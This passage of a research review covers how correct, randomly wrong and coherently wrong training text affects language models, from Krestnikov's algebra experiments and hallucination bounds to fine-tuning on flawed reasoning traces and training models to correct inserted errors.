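Comparing the probability of the correct answer with that of one false answer is a misleading way to measure such a preference when errors can take several forms. Suppose half the solutions to a type of problem give the one correct answer, and the other half are spread evenly over four false answers. A model that only copies these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each false answer 0.125. The correct answer is then more probable than any single false one, with $0.5/(0.5+0.125)=80\%$ of their combined probability, even though the model would give a false answer half the time.

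Krestnikov's solution is to count all the false forms. If $c$ is the correct answer and $f_1,\dots,f_n$ are all the false answers that the error generator could have produced, the aggregate share is

$$S=\frac{P(c)}{P(c)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(f_i)}.$$

In the example, $S=0.5/(0.5+4\times0.125)=0.5$. A model that copies the frequencies therefore scores 50% no matter how many forms the errors take. A higher score means the model favours the correct answer.

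### Random errors lose a little, a coherent rule loses nothing

With random errors, the correct answer had an aggregate share of 59.0% in the 86-million-parameter model. When Krestnikov compared it only with the one false answer that appeared in the corpus, the correct answer had a share of 77.6% and was the more likely of the two in 87.4% of pairs. These simpler measures exaggerated the model's advantage over chance three- to fourfold.

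The remaining nine points are a real but modest preference. They must come from the way a limited network learns rather than from the training objective, since a perfect predictor of this kind of text would match its frequencies and score 50%. This may happen because one correct rule is easier to learn than many arbitrary mistakes.

Below 86 million parameters, models trained on the main corpus showed no sign of a preference, with shares of 18.6%, 31.6% and 44.1% for the three smaller sizes. A model that can't do the mathematics also spreads its probability over wrong answers, so a score below 50% does not mean that it prefers falsehood. Krestnikov checked this by training models on a related set of problems with no false answers. The correct answer should have had a share of 100%, but it had 64.1% in the smallest model and 99.7% in the largest. On a second corpus, in which each problem appeared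 only once, with either a correct or an incorrect solution, the preference was already visible at 12 million parameters (57.6%) and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

With a coherent false rule, the models gave false answers about as much probability as correct ones. The correct answer's share was 43.5 to 48.8% across the four sizes. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the false answers being slightly shorter on average, which gave the model fewer characters to predict and so raised their probability. Among answers of equal length, the correct answer's share was 46.7 to 49.3% on the main corpus and 49.3 to 49.9% on the second.

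When Krestnikov changed the proportions of correct and false solutions, the models' preferences followed the majority. With 40% correct solutions and 60% from the coherent false rule, the smallest model preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs. With 20% correct, it preferred the false answer in 90%. Each problem here has only one false answer, so the pairwise comparison is fair. A model that matched the training frequencies exactly would prefer the false answer in every pair once the false rule had a majority, so the smallest model was reproducing the frequencies imperfectly rather than resisting the false rule.

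Random errors also lowered the probability of the correct answer as they became more common, but by less than their frequency would suggest. With four random errors for each correct solution, a model that matched these frequencies would give the correct answer a probability of 20%. The 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1%.

Krestnikov also had the models generate their own solutions to 500 problems, always choosing the most likely next character, and checked the answers with algebra software.

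| Parameters | Correct answers after random errors | Correct answers after coherent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 31.1% | 20.8% |
| 12 million | 46.7% | 31.7% |
| 26 million | 50.5% | 36.1% |
| 86 million | 52.8% | 35.5% |

The difference appears at every size, even where the aggregate share showed no preference, because random errors spread probability across many false answers. The correct answer can then be the most likely single answer without gaining any probability. For a user who sees only the most likely answer, scattered errors in the corpus are therefore less harmful than a consistent one, whether or not the model favours the truth. The largest gap at 86 million parameters was in factoring, where the model trained with random errors solved 70.4% of problems and the one trained with coherent errors 38.3%. No model solved any multi-step arithmetic problems.

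To see whether the result extends beyond mathematics, Krestnikov altered names, dates and numbers in Wikipedia paragraphs and trained models on a mixture of true and altered text. One version replaced each name with the same substitute every time. The models preferred the true paragraph in 45.9 to 48.7% of pairs, so they again didn't filter out the consistent substitution. As with the corpus that calls France "Japan", this doesn't show whether such a model has false beliefs or has only learned new names.

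The other version chose each substitute at random, and the models preferred the true paragraph in about 70% of pairs. The typical paragraph had eight altered items, which could be wrong in so many ways that a model copying only frequencies would prefer the true paragraph in almost every pair. The 70% is therefore not evidence of a preference for truth. Paragraphs with a single name did not solve the problem, because there were about 2,800 possible substitutes and even a model trained on unaltered text gave the true name only 5.6% of the total probability. For natural text, the experiment supports only the finding about coherent substitution.

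### When a model can learn which falsehood to expect

The first version of Krestnikov's paper proposed compression as the explanation. A correct rule and a consistent false rule can both be stated briefly, but random errors have to be listed one by one. If training favours whatever is shortest to describe, the correct answer should have a larger advantage as the false system becomes more complicated.

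Krestnikov tested this in two ways. The first increased the number of false rules from one to ten and assigned them to problems at random. The correct answer did far better in pairwise comparisons, but its aggregate share fell from 47.9 to 38.7%. The second used a false rule that stored between one and 64 constants. In the 86-million-parameter model, the correct answer's share against the single false answer in the corpus rose from 55.6 to 71.8%, while its aggregate share went from 55.6 to 51.3%. More complicated false systems had only split the probability of a false answer among more alternatives.

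Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that the preference grows with the length of the false system's description. Krestnikov also withdrew two other claims from the first version. One was that coherent errors push the correct answer below chance, which was an effect of answer length. The other was that the preference for truth exists at every model size. Compression is still in the title, but in the latest version Krestnikov presents it as the motivation for the work rather than a mechanism the experiments measured.

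The second test also produced an exception. With only one stored constant, the false answers follow a single rule, so the probability of the correct answer should have stayed near 50%. Instead it was 55.6% in the largest model and 62.6% in the smallest. This was the only coherent false rule in the study that was clearly less probable than the correct answer, and the reason is unknown.

A later experiment varied whether the model could learn which false answer the corpus would use. Each problem had about 17 possible false answers. In one condition, the choice among them was random. In another, it depended on the last digit of one number in the problem, through a fixed table of ten offsets. For example, when one factor ended in 7, the product given in the corpus might always be too high by the same amount. In other conditions, the choice depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn,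 or on a sum of all the numbers in the problem, which the models never learned. Krestnikov trained these models from scratch at sizes from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters and compared answers of equal length.

| How the corpus chose the false answer | Aggregate share of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| From all the numbers (never learned) | 53.2–56.1% |
| From two or three digits (partly learned; 418 and 474 million only) | 47.6–49.2% |
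| From one digit (learnable) | 43.1–44.7% |
| By one coherent rule | 49.3–50.7% |
| No false answers in the corpus | 96.4–99.0% |

The correct answer had an advantage only when the model could not predict the error. When one digit was enough to predict the error, the correct answer's share fell about six points below the 50% expected from a model that copies the frequencies in its training data.

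The results don't show that these models preferred the false system. The 474-million-parameter model assigned the correct answer 43.4% of the total probability across all the answers, or 65.1% when compared only with the false answer that the corpus would have used. That expected false answer therefore had roughly 23% of the total, and the remaining false answers had a third. A model that had fully learned this corpus would have divided its probability equally between the correct answer and the expected false one and given the others nothing. The correct answer's low share might therefore reflect a shift toward the false system or less confidence in the arithmetic. Krestnikov notes that the saved results can't distinguish these explanations, partly because the corpora did not contain the same problems.

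The evidence is also limited in scale and domain. The preference against random errors appears on both mathematical corpora only at 86 million parameters. The runs with more than a billion parameters used at most two random starting points per condition and covered less than half the training data. A 413-million-parameter model of an older design scored only 51.2% with random errors, so the preference may depend on the model's design. Computing the aggregate share also requires a complete list of possible false answers, which few natural subjects have. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

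### What two rules at parity show about concepts

A model that gives equal probability to $2x+15$ and $2x+5$ has to be able to work out both. Both require multiplying 3 by $2x$ and subtracting $4x$, and they differ only in whether the 3 also multiplies the 5. The false examples therefore train most of the same algebra as the correct ones, as the separation view would predict.

We can't tell from the equal probabilities how the network produces the two answers. It might carry out one shared calculation that branches at the 5, or it might have learned two unrelated procedures. Joshi and colleagues used probes to find both a true and a false answer inside the same network, but the agent names in their text indicated which answer to give. Krestnikov's problems have no such names, so until the first wrong step appears, the model can only split its probability between the two rules. It favors neither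 by default, so it endorses neither in the sense used here.

The accuracies in the table of written answers measure conclusions, so the lower scores of the models trained with coherent errors don't by themselves support the holist. Both $2x+5$, which follows from the false rule, and a meaningless string count as wrong. A better test of the concept would state one of the two rules in the prompt and ask the model to apply it. If the model could follow either rule on request, its grasp of the algebra would be intact, but if it mixed them up, the contradiction would have damaged that grasp.

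Context could also help a model distinguish the rules, as it did for the networks that Ravfogel and colleagues trained on text in which false statements occurred together. If every page of a corpus contained ten problems solved by the same rule, the first solution would show which rule to expect in the other nine. A mixture of correct and false textbooks has this structure, unlike a collection of isolated answers.

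A false rule can also conflict with other things a model learns. For example, the rule $a(b+c) = ab+c$ conflicts with arithmetic when $a=2$ and $b=c=1$, because the left side is 4 and the right side is 3. Krestnikov took solutions with coherent errors and added checks that linked different kinds of problem. The smallest models then preferred the correct solution in 70.9% of pairs, up from 47.2%, and the 86-million-parameter models in 60.5%, up from 51.4%. Krestnikov did not measure the aggregate share here, so some of the gain may be an artefact. If the gain is real, a consistent falsehood is easier to reject when the text connects it to facts it contradicts. A broad pretraining corpus contains many more such connections than 5,000 algebra problems do, although a popular misconception may rarely appear next to the facts that refute it.

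### Errors from error-free text

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) explains that pretraining produces errors even when the corpus contains none, because writing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them.

Imagine a test that consists half of valid statements and half of false ones chosen at random. Any language model can take it if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$, where $|\mathcal E|$ is the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

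$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{test}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta.$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that the model writes a false statement, $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{test}}$ is the fraction of the test it gets wrong, and $|\mathcal V|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures poor calibration as the difference between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often the training text does. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small.

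Suppose a model is asked for the birthday of someone the corpus never mentions. There are 364 wrong dates and one right one, so $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$ is close to zero. The model can't recognise the right date, so it gets about half the test wrong and the first term is about 1. If the model is well calibrated, it will almost always state a wrong birthday. It could avoid this by always writing "I don't know", but then it would predict the corpus poorly, because the corpus usually states the date.

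A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how many facts are missing from a corpus by counting those that appear only once. If a large share of the birthdays in a corpus occur just once, many others probably don't occur at all. Capitals of countries appear many times, so the argument sets no minimum error rate for them, and base models rarely get them wrong. Base models also rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns they can learn.

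Invented birthdays are scattered errors because they follow no false rule, and a model can make them even if its concept of a birthday is correct. But a model trained on clean text can also make consistent errors if it can't represent a distinction. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an old type of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If the sentences about "she" and "he" are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however many correct sentences it was trained on.

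*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the paper, describes a more recent case. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, probably because it processes tokens such as "SEE" rather than individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one D. DeepSeek-V3's mistake therefore need not have come from a false statement about spelling in its training text.

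False statements in the corpus add to these errors, which the earlier version of the paper treats as too obvious to formalize. But the lower bound applies only to well-calibrated models. Post-training can reduce the error rate below it by teaching a model to say "I don't know", though this makes the model worse at predicting the text it learned from.

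## Training on reasoning that reaches wrong answers

The models in Krestnikov's experiments started with no knowledge of algebra. Developers more often take a pretrained model and fine-tune it on reasoning traces, which are step-by-step solutions usually written by a stronger model. They normally throw away the traces that end in a wrong answer. Several research groups have trained on these traces instead, and their models often improved anyway.

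A trace can be wrong in its final answer, in a local step or in its method, and these faults don't always occur together. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) gives two model-written solutions to the same problem. A student must choose four courses from English, Algebra, Geometry, History, Art and Latin, including English and at least one mathematics course. The first trace correctly divides the possibilities into three cases (both mathematics courses, only algebra, or only geometry), but counts six choices instead of three in two of the cases and arrives at 15. The correct total is nine. The second trace counts the case with both mathematics courses three times and gets nine by luck. A developer who checks only final answers would keep the second trace and reject the first, even though only the first uses a correct method.

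### Wrong-answer traces compared with human solutions

Chandra and colleagues fine-tuned small pretrained models on solutions written by people, model-written solutions with correct answers, and model-written solutions with wrong answers. For MATH, a set of competition problems, they had 7,500 human solutions. They had the model Gemma-2-27B attempt each problem 64 times, then randomly picked one attempt with the correct answer and one with a wrong answer, where available. This produced 5,809 correct-answer traces and 6,076 wrong-answer traces. For GSM8K, a set of school word problems, they used only 594 solutions of each kind. A third task, Countdown, involves combining given numbers to reach a target and has no human solutions.

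The table shows the percentage of test problems that each model solved. The second column of figures is for the original model with four worked examples in its prompt.

| Task and model | Before fine-tuning | Four examples in prompt | Human solutions | Wrong-answer traces | Correct-answer traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 17 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 13 | 19 | 19 | 23 | 22 |
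| MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53 | 35 | 56 | 53 | 52 |
| GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B | 9 | 25 | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 39 | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| Countdown, Gemma-2-2B | 0 | 6 | – | 16 | 36 |
| Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 16 | – | 21 | 38 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 9 | – | 18 | 34 |

On MATH, wrong-answer traces helped Gemma-2-2B slightly more than flawless human solutions. The differences on this test are small, and each fine-tuning figure is the best test result in that setting. Llama averaged 15% with wrong-answer traces and 17% with human solutions, which reverses the order in the table. The advantage of wrong-answer traces on GSM8K is much larger and also appears in the averages.

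Correct answers mattered most in Countdown, which none of the models could do at first without examples. Among the wrong answers, Chandra and colleagues kept only those that followed the rules of the task. For example, one trace for making 57 from 50, 42, 63 and 86 contained 86 − 42 + 50 − 63, which uses each number once but equals 31. A model can learn from this what a legal expression looks like, but not how to reach the target.

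In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in models with up to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned five models on mathematical traces that were either all correct or all wrong. Mathematics scores after the two kinds of training were within five points of each other, and neither kind was consistently better. On tests of general reasoning, the models trained on wrong traces scored about 10 to 15 points higher.

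But many of these traces may not have contained bad reasoning. When the researchers had another model classify the errors, it put 2,599 of the 3,660 mathematical traces in a category called "Evaluation System", which suggests a problem with the marking. Their second data set, on general-knowledge questions, is better evidence because only 2,024 of its 8,697 wrong traces received that label. Models trained on these wrong traces scored two to five points lower on general reasoning than those trained on correct ones, except for Llama, which scored higher. On mathematics, the results ranged from one point lower to four points higher.

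In *Hint Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning on 1,000 unfiltered traces also worked better than fine-tuning on the 421 with correct answers (50.0% against 43.3% on a competition test). But the unfiltered set was more than twice as large and kept more of the long attempts at hard problems.

### Familiar style or valid steps?

Chandra and colleagues propose that models learn more easily from text that resembles their own output. When training began, Gemma-2-2B had an average loss of 0.86 on the human solutions and 0.55 to 0.59 on the model-written ones. To test this idea, they had Gemma-2-27B paraphrase the human solutions without changing their content. Training on the paraphrases instead of the originals raised accuracy on MATH from 17 to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30 to 37% for Gemma-2-9B. Gemma-2-9B had reached only 34% with correct-answer traces.

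A familiar style can't be the whole explanation. Li, Xi and colleagues (*On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, 2026) fine-tuned four pretrained models on correct traces for the same set of about 500,000 problems, written by either DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b. Training loss fell to between 0.2 and 0.3 on the DeepSeek traces but only to about 0.6 on the gpt-oss traces, so the models could predict the DeepSeek traces more easily. Yet the models scored about 5 to 21 points higher after training on the gpt-oss traces. The researchers attribute this to DeepSeek's traces often branching into new ideas without developing them, which the trained models then did too.

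Chandra and colleagues' second explanation is that failed solutions contain valid steps. They read ten of Gemma-2-27B's wrong-answer traces and found only minor problems in six. They then asked the same model for traces that were wrong throughout. In one problem, 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade, and the task is to find how many lemons make 4 gallons. The flawed trace multiplies the ratio by the square root of the number of lemons, later divides by a cube root, and gets 9.26 instead of 3.

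The researchers mixed these flawed traces with correct-answer ones and fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on the result. Its accuracy on MATH fell from 23% with no flawed traces to 18%, 14%, 12% and 8% as the share of flawed traces rose to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. Training only on flawed traces left the model worse than it was before training. Its starting loss on them was 0.59, almost the same as the 0.58 on ordinary wrong-answer traces, but training on the ordinary ones had raised its accuracy to 19%. Since the two sets were about equally predictable to the model, the valid steps in the ordinary traces probably explain most of the 11-point difference in accuracy.

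Chandra and colleagues measured final answers, so the score of 8% doesn't show whether training damaged the model's concept of ratios or only taught it to write absurd solutions.

### Local errors and errors that spread

Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, used a program to write the traces, which let them control the errors exactly. They fine-tuned Pythia-410m, a small pretrained model, on tasks such as adding numbers of up to ten digits and finding the median of a list. In one version of the data, the program finished each calculation correctly and then replaced some digits at random, so a wrong digit in one line didn't affect the next. In the other, it changed digits during the calculation, so the mistake carried into every later line that used them.

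The model learned addition perfectly even when local errors corrupted 70% of the digits in every trace, and failed only at 90%. Errors that spread did far more damage. At rates above 30%, the model could not reliably learn to divide by two, which finding a median sometimes requires, and at rates above 50%, performance collapsed on every task.

Havrilla and Iyer suggest that a model can check a doubtful line against several earlier ones, so it depends less on any single line. Once an error has spread, few reliable lines remain to check against. Spreading errors also made the traces longer, which may have caused some of the harm. Each of these errors began with a random change, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if every trace applied the same false rule.

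In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) fine-tuned the pretrained model OLMo-2-1B on GSM8K solutions with realistic mistakes inserted, such as multiplying instead of dividing. Some solutions had wrong steps and a wrong answer, some had wrong steps and the right answer, and some had correct steps and a wrong answer. The model solved 43.6% of problems within two attempts after training on the original solutions, but 13.8% on average when every training solution had a fault.

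Training on correct steps followed by a wrong answer did the most harm, and training on wrong steps followed by the right answer did the least. Errors in the first equation also did more harm than errors in the last, which fits the finding that errors are worse when they spread to later steps.

These losses are much larger than the results on wrong-answer traces would suggest. But Chandra and colleagues compared human solutions with model-written ones in a different style, whereas Misra and colleagues changed only the correctness, kept the style the same, and found that errors clearly hurt performance.

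### The order of steps and the content of each step

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, studied long reasoning traces, in which a model tries an approach, checks it and sometimes goes back. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model already trained as an assistant, on 4,618 such traces and on altered versions of them. They also fine-tuned it on an equal number of traces that reached wrong answers.

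| Traces used for fine-tuning | Average score on four mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% |
| All digits random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5% |

The errors from random digits probably cancel out, as those from random labels did in the image experiments by Rolnick and colleagues. With 70% of the digits replaced at random, the correct digit still appears 37% of the time and each wrong one only 7%. If all of them are replaced, the correct digit appears no more often than any other.

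Shuffling the steps left each one intact but removed the whole benefit of training. Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters far more than the content of its steps, but they use "content" to mean answers, digits and words such as "wait". None of their altered traces consistently used a false method, so the experiment doesn't show that training on one would be harmless. The exact score differences are uncertain because one of the four tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems.

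Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, went further by giving each problem a trace from a different one. They trained networks from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a trace of a standard search algorithm exploring it, and a correct path. In the swapped version, the trace came from another maze, but the path still solved the example's own maze.

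Networks trained without search records solved 10.0% of new mazes of the same type. Training with correct records raised this to 79.9%, and training with swapped records raised it to 83.3%. In a smaller experiment, swapping a few records reduced accuracy, but swapping nearly all of them restored it. The researchers infer that consistent records matter more than correct ones.

The networks had not learned from false reasoning, though. Every search record was valid for some maze, and every path was correct, so the networks could have learned to solve mazes from the paths. Producing the record may just have given them more computation before they answered.

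A later experiment by some of the same researchers found no such benefit. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained networks from scratch on generated school word problems that needed up to 15 operations. On new problems within this range, networks trained on correct traces solved 100%, those trained without traces solved 88%, and those trained on swapped traces solved 82%. On problems with 20 operations, the scores were 83%, 18% and 17%, and always answering zero would score about 15%.

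One likely reason is that a long word problem needs a chain of intermediate results, which a trace about different quantities does not supply. Scrambling the words in the opening sentences, which make up about a fifth of each trace, did no harm. The later sentences still contained the rest of the calculation.

### Does fine-tuning teach the skill or draw it out?

A simpler explanation for many of the fine-tuning results is that the model may have already learned to solve the problems in pretraining, and fine-tuning only taught it to lay out its work in a useful form. A wrong trace can teach that form as well as a correct one. If so, the errors would be harmless because the model isn't learning any mathematics from the traces.

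Misra and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for this view. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B on eight very short traces with false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, and then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to GSM8K problems. The model solved 69.3% of test problems within two attempts. It solved 60.7% when the initial fine-tuning used thousands of correct solutions instead, and 35.0% when they skipped that step and used only reinforcement learning. Eight false sums can't have taught the model how to solve word problems, so it must have learned this in pretraining or during the reinforcement learning.

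Given 32 attempts, even the model that had skipped the initial fine-tuning solved 80.1% of the problems. Training on the false sums had mainly made it more reliable at something it could already do occasionally.

In the study of shuffled steps, Li and colleagues also found that training fewer than 5% of the model's parameters worked about as well as training all of them, which suggests that the model needed little new knowledge. In the experiments by Chandra and colleagues, four examples in the prompt helped Gemma-2-2B and Llama on MATH as much as fine-tuning on the human solutions did. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which was already good at MATH, gained almost nothing from any of the traces.

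This explanation works less well for unfamiliar tasks. In Countdown, training on correct-answer traces gave at least nearly twice the accuracy of training on wrong-answer traces, although the same model had written both. Havrilla and Iyer chose their step-by-step calculations partly because such text is rare in pretraining data, and errors that spread from step to step prevented their model from learning the calculations. Correctness seems to matter more when a model is learning a skill than when it already has it.

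Evidence that a model tolerates wrong traces in fine-tuning is weak evidence that it would tolerate them in pretraining, because a model in pretraining has no concepts from an earlier stage to rely on. It would have to learn them from the flawed traces or from other text in the corpus. Havrilla and Iyer recommend removing documents with many errors that spread to later steps from pretraining data, but they tested only fine-tuning and prompting.

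The experiments are more informative about whether bad text destroys concepts a model already has. Misra and colleagues found that reinforcement learning brought the models trained on corrupted solutions back to about 60%, on average within half a point of the model trained on correct solutions. This suggests the corrupted solutions did no lasting damage. But the reinforcement learning used thousands of problems and 40,000 steps, so it could have either repaired a damaged skill or revealed an intact one. The brief retraining proposed for the falling bodies would be a better way to tell which happened.

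### Reasoning wrongly on request

Some developers want a model to make mistakes, for example so that it can play a confused student in teacher training. Ross and Andreas (2025) note in *Learning to Make Mistakes* that current models are much worse at simulating students' errors than at solving the problems correctly. To simulate an error, a model has to work out what follows from a particular false belief, including which parts of the correct method the student would still use.

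Ross and Andreas's method needs no examples of real students' mistakes. Suppose the problem is to find the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10, which is 27. A language model first proposes wrong answers, such as 17. A second model infers a misconception that would explain this answer, perhaps that the range is the largest number in the list. A third model then answers the problem as a student with that misconception would. If it also gives 17, the misconception probably explains the answer, and the example gets more weight in training. Ross and Andreas fine-tune the second and third models on these examples, use them to generate new ones, and repeat.

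The models were tested on school mathematics questions for which teachers had identified the misconception behind each wrong answer. Training improved the accuracy of the simulated answers by up to 9% and the identification of misconceptions by 15%.

This is close to the test proposed for Krestnikov's two algebra rules, in which the prompt states a rule and the model has to apply it. The training traces are wrong in both method and answer, but each comes with a description of the false belief behind it, so a model can learn to reason from the belief without treating it as true. One could test this by asking the trained student model for the range without mentioning a misconception. If it answers 27, it has learned to associate the false rule with the students who hold it, whereas if it answers 17, the false rule has become its default.

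## Errors followed by their correction

A wrong reasoning trace usually reaches its wrong answer without any sign of where the error occurred, but some texts point out their errors, such as a textbook that shows a common mistake and then the right method. Next-token prediction trains a model to write both the mistake and the correction, so such text could teach the model to make the mistake or to recognise and correct errors. Including corrected errors in the training data greatly improved models pretrained on synthetic word problems, but barely helped models fine-tuned on multiplication.

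### Wrong steps in synthetic word problems

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, pretrained transformers on school math word problems generated by a program. The arithmetic is easy because the numbers wrap around at 23 and so stay small. The hard part is ordering the steps, since a solver can compute a quantity only after finding everything it depends on. In the medium set, the training problems needed at most 15 operations and the hardest test problems needed 23.

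Models trained on correct solutions most often went wrong by starting on a quantity too early, so the researchers inserted errors of this kind into the training solutions. At the start of each step, with probability $r$ (the retry rate), their program wrote the name of a quantity that was not ready, followed by a special token, BACK. It then repeated the draw, so several errors could come before one correct step. The average number of errors before each correct step is

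$$r+r^2+r^3+\dots=\frac{r}{1-r},$$

which is a quarter when $r=0.2$ and one when $r=0.5$.

Suppose a library has 17 chairs, a gym has 13, and a hall has as many as both together. A solution with one inserted error would look like this:

> Define library's chairs as p; so p = 17.
>
> Define hall's chairs as BACK.
>
> Define gym's chairs as q; so q = 13.
>
> Define hall's chairs as r; so r = p + q = 17 + 13 = 7.

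The second line names the hall before the number of chairs in the gym is known, and BACK cancels the step before any number appears, so the solution never builds on the error. The inserted error is a step attempted too early. It makes no false claim, such as a wrong sum, that could spread to later lines the way the most damaging errors did in Havrilla and Iyer's experiments.

The table shows accuracy on medium problems with 23 operations, in two formats. Every model was trained on the same number of tokens, so models whose data had more inserted errors trained on fewer problems.

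| Retry rate in pretraining | Description before question | Question before description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no errors) | 77.7% | 78.3% |
| 0.05 | 83.9% | 78.8% |
| 0.1 | 90.6% | 81.7% |
| 0.2 | 91.6% | 88.3% |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 94.5% |
| 0.5, errors masked | 94.8% | 93.2% |

The models made far fewer errors than their training solutions contained. At a retry rate of 0.2, a 20-step training solution contains about five errors, but a model trained on such solutions retried fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. At a rate of 0.5, a 20-step solution contains about 20 errors, and the model trained at that rate retried two to four times per problem. The models still found the shortest solutions, without computing quantities they didn't need.

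Ye and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of the errors, which divides their probability among the wrong choices, as it did in Krestnikov's algebra. If two quantities are ready at some point and eight are not, a retry rate of 0.5 gives each wrong choice a probability of about 6% and each right one 25%. If the program had inserted a predictable error instead, that error would have had a probability of 50%, and the model would probably have written it and then corrected it.

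The last row of the table shows the effect of loss masking, in which a model reads certain tokens but is not trained to produce them. Masking the wrong quantities made little difference, presumably because the model benefits from learning when to write BACK, which it can do whether or not it also learns to predict the error. Solutions with corrected errors provide labelled examples of quantities that are not ready, which correct solutions never include.

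But the labels have to be fairly reliable. In another version, the program took a quantity from a later step of the solution and inserted it earlier, without checking whether it could already be computed there. In the example above, it might cancel the gym's chairs at the start, even though a solver could validly begin with them. At a retry rate of 0.2, this version worked almost as well as the real errors in the first format, with an accuracy of 91.0%. At 0.5, accuracy dropped to 61.1%, well below that of a model trained without errors. One likely reason is that BACK followed so many valid steps that it no longer distinguished them from invalid ones.

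### Detecting an error and repairing it

Models pretrained only on correct solutions could already detect many errors. Ye and colleagues trained a probe to predict, from a model's activations just after it had named a quantity, whether that quantity was ready to be computed. The probe was right 99% of the time across all quantities, but it detected only about 60% of the model's own mistakes.

As the model wrote, the researchers had software delete any step where the probe signalled an error and make the model try again, up to ten times per solution. On the hardest medium problems, this raised accuracy only from 78% to about 80%. Even a detector that is 99% accurate misses some errors, and the model can repeat an error when it tries again. Pretraining on corrected errors had raised accuracy to about 94%, so Ye and colleagues conclude that correcting an error is a different skill from detecting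 it.

Small-scale fine-tuning did not teach this skill. The researchers took a model pretrained on correct solutions and fine-tuned it on solutions with corrected errors using LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. At a retry rate of 0.2, accuracy in the first format was between 63 and 79%, depending on the settings, compared with 78% before fine-tuning. Masking did matter here, raising accuracy from 63 to 74% in the smallest version. Accuracy reached 88% when they instead trained all the parameters on as much text as the original pretraining used.

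In *RetrySQL*, Raczkowska, Belluzzo and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on a practical task, translating questions into SQL, a database query language. They continued pretraining a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 9,135 questions, each with written reasoning steps and a query. In some versions of this data, they put a later step too early and followed it with a token that cancelled it. The model answered 54.7% of test questions correctly after training on error-free steps, and 58.7% after training on data with cancelled steps at a retry rate of 0.2.

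In this study, Raczkowska and colleagues used LoRA only on the data with errors, and it reached at most 50.1%. They take this as confirmation that LoRA can't teach a model to correct itself. But without a LoRA run on error-free steps, we can't tell whether the method failed to teach correction or just taught the whole task less well.

### Errors injected during fine-tuning

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried to apply a training method from self-driving cars to reasoning. A driving system trained only on correct driving drifted towards the edge of its lane because its training included no examples of returning from there. Its developers solved the problem by randomly shifting the camera's position in training and teaching the system to steer back.

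The researchers fine-tuned three small assistants, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, on four-digit multiplication and four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. In the training data, 80% of the solutions were correct and 20% contained between one and four errors. To inject an error, a program replaced a correct step with a wrong step, an acknowledgement of the mistake, and the correct step. For example, a solution to 1234 × 5678 that required adding 9,872 and 86,380 might give 106,252, followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct sum, 96,252. The researchers masked the wrong step, so the models received it as input but were not trained to produce it.

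The injected errors closely resembled real ones. Wu and colleagues designed their program to imitate the mistakes that models made after fine-tuning on correct solutions. To check the match for multiplication, they collected 100 real errors from each model and sampled 10,000 injected errors for each step where one occurred. The injected errors included the exact real error in 95.3% of cases for Qwen, 99.0% for Gemma and 96.0% for Llama.

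The researchers then gave each fine-tuned model a partial solution that ended with an error. They counted the error as recognised if the model's next step admitted a mistake, and as corrected if the step after that was also right. Some errors came from the program, and others came from a twin fine-tuned only on correct solutions, to approximate the errors the model would make by itself.

The models recognized these natural errors much less often than injected ones. Qwen's recognition rate on Sudoku fell from 94% for injected errors to 8% for natural ones, and Gemma's on multiplication fell from 83% to 20%. Qwen did better on multiplication, where its recognition rate fell only from 100% to 78%, but its correction rate fell from 99% to 40%. When it failed to correct an error, it repeated the original error a quarter of the time. Sampling more randomly did little to improve the models' corrections.

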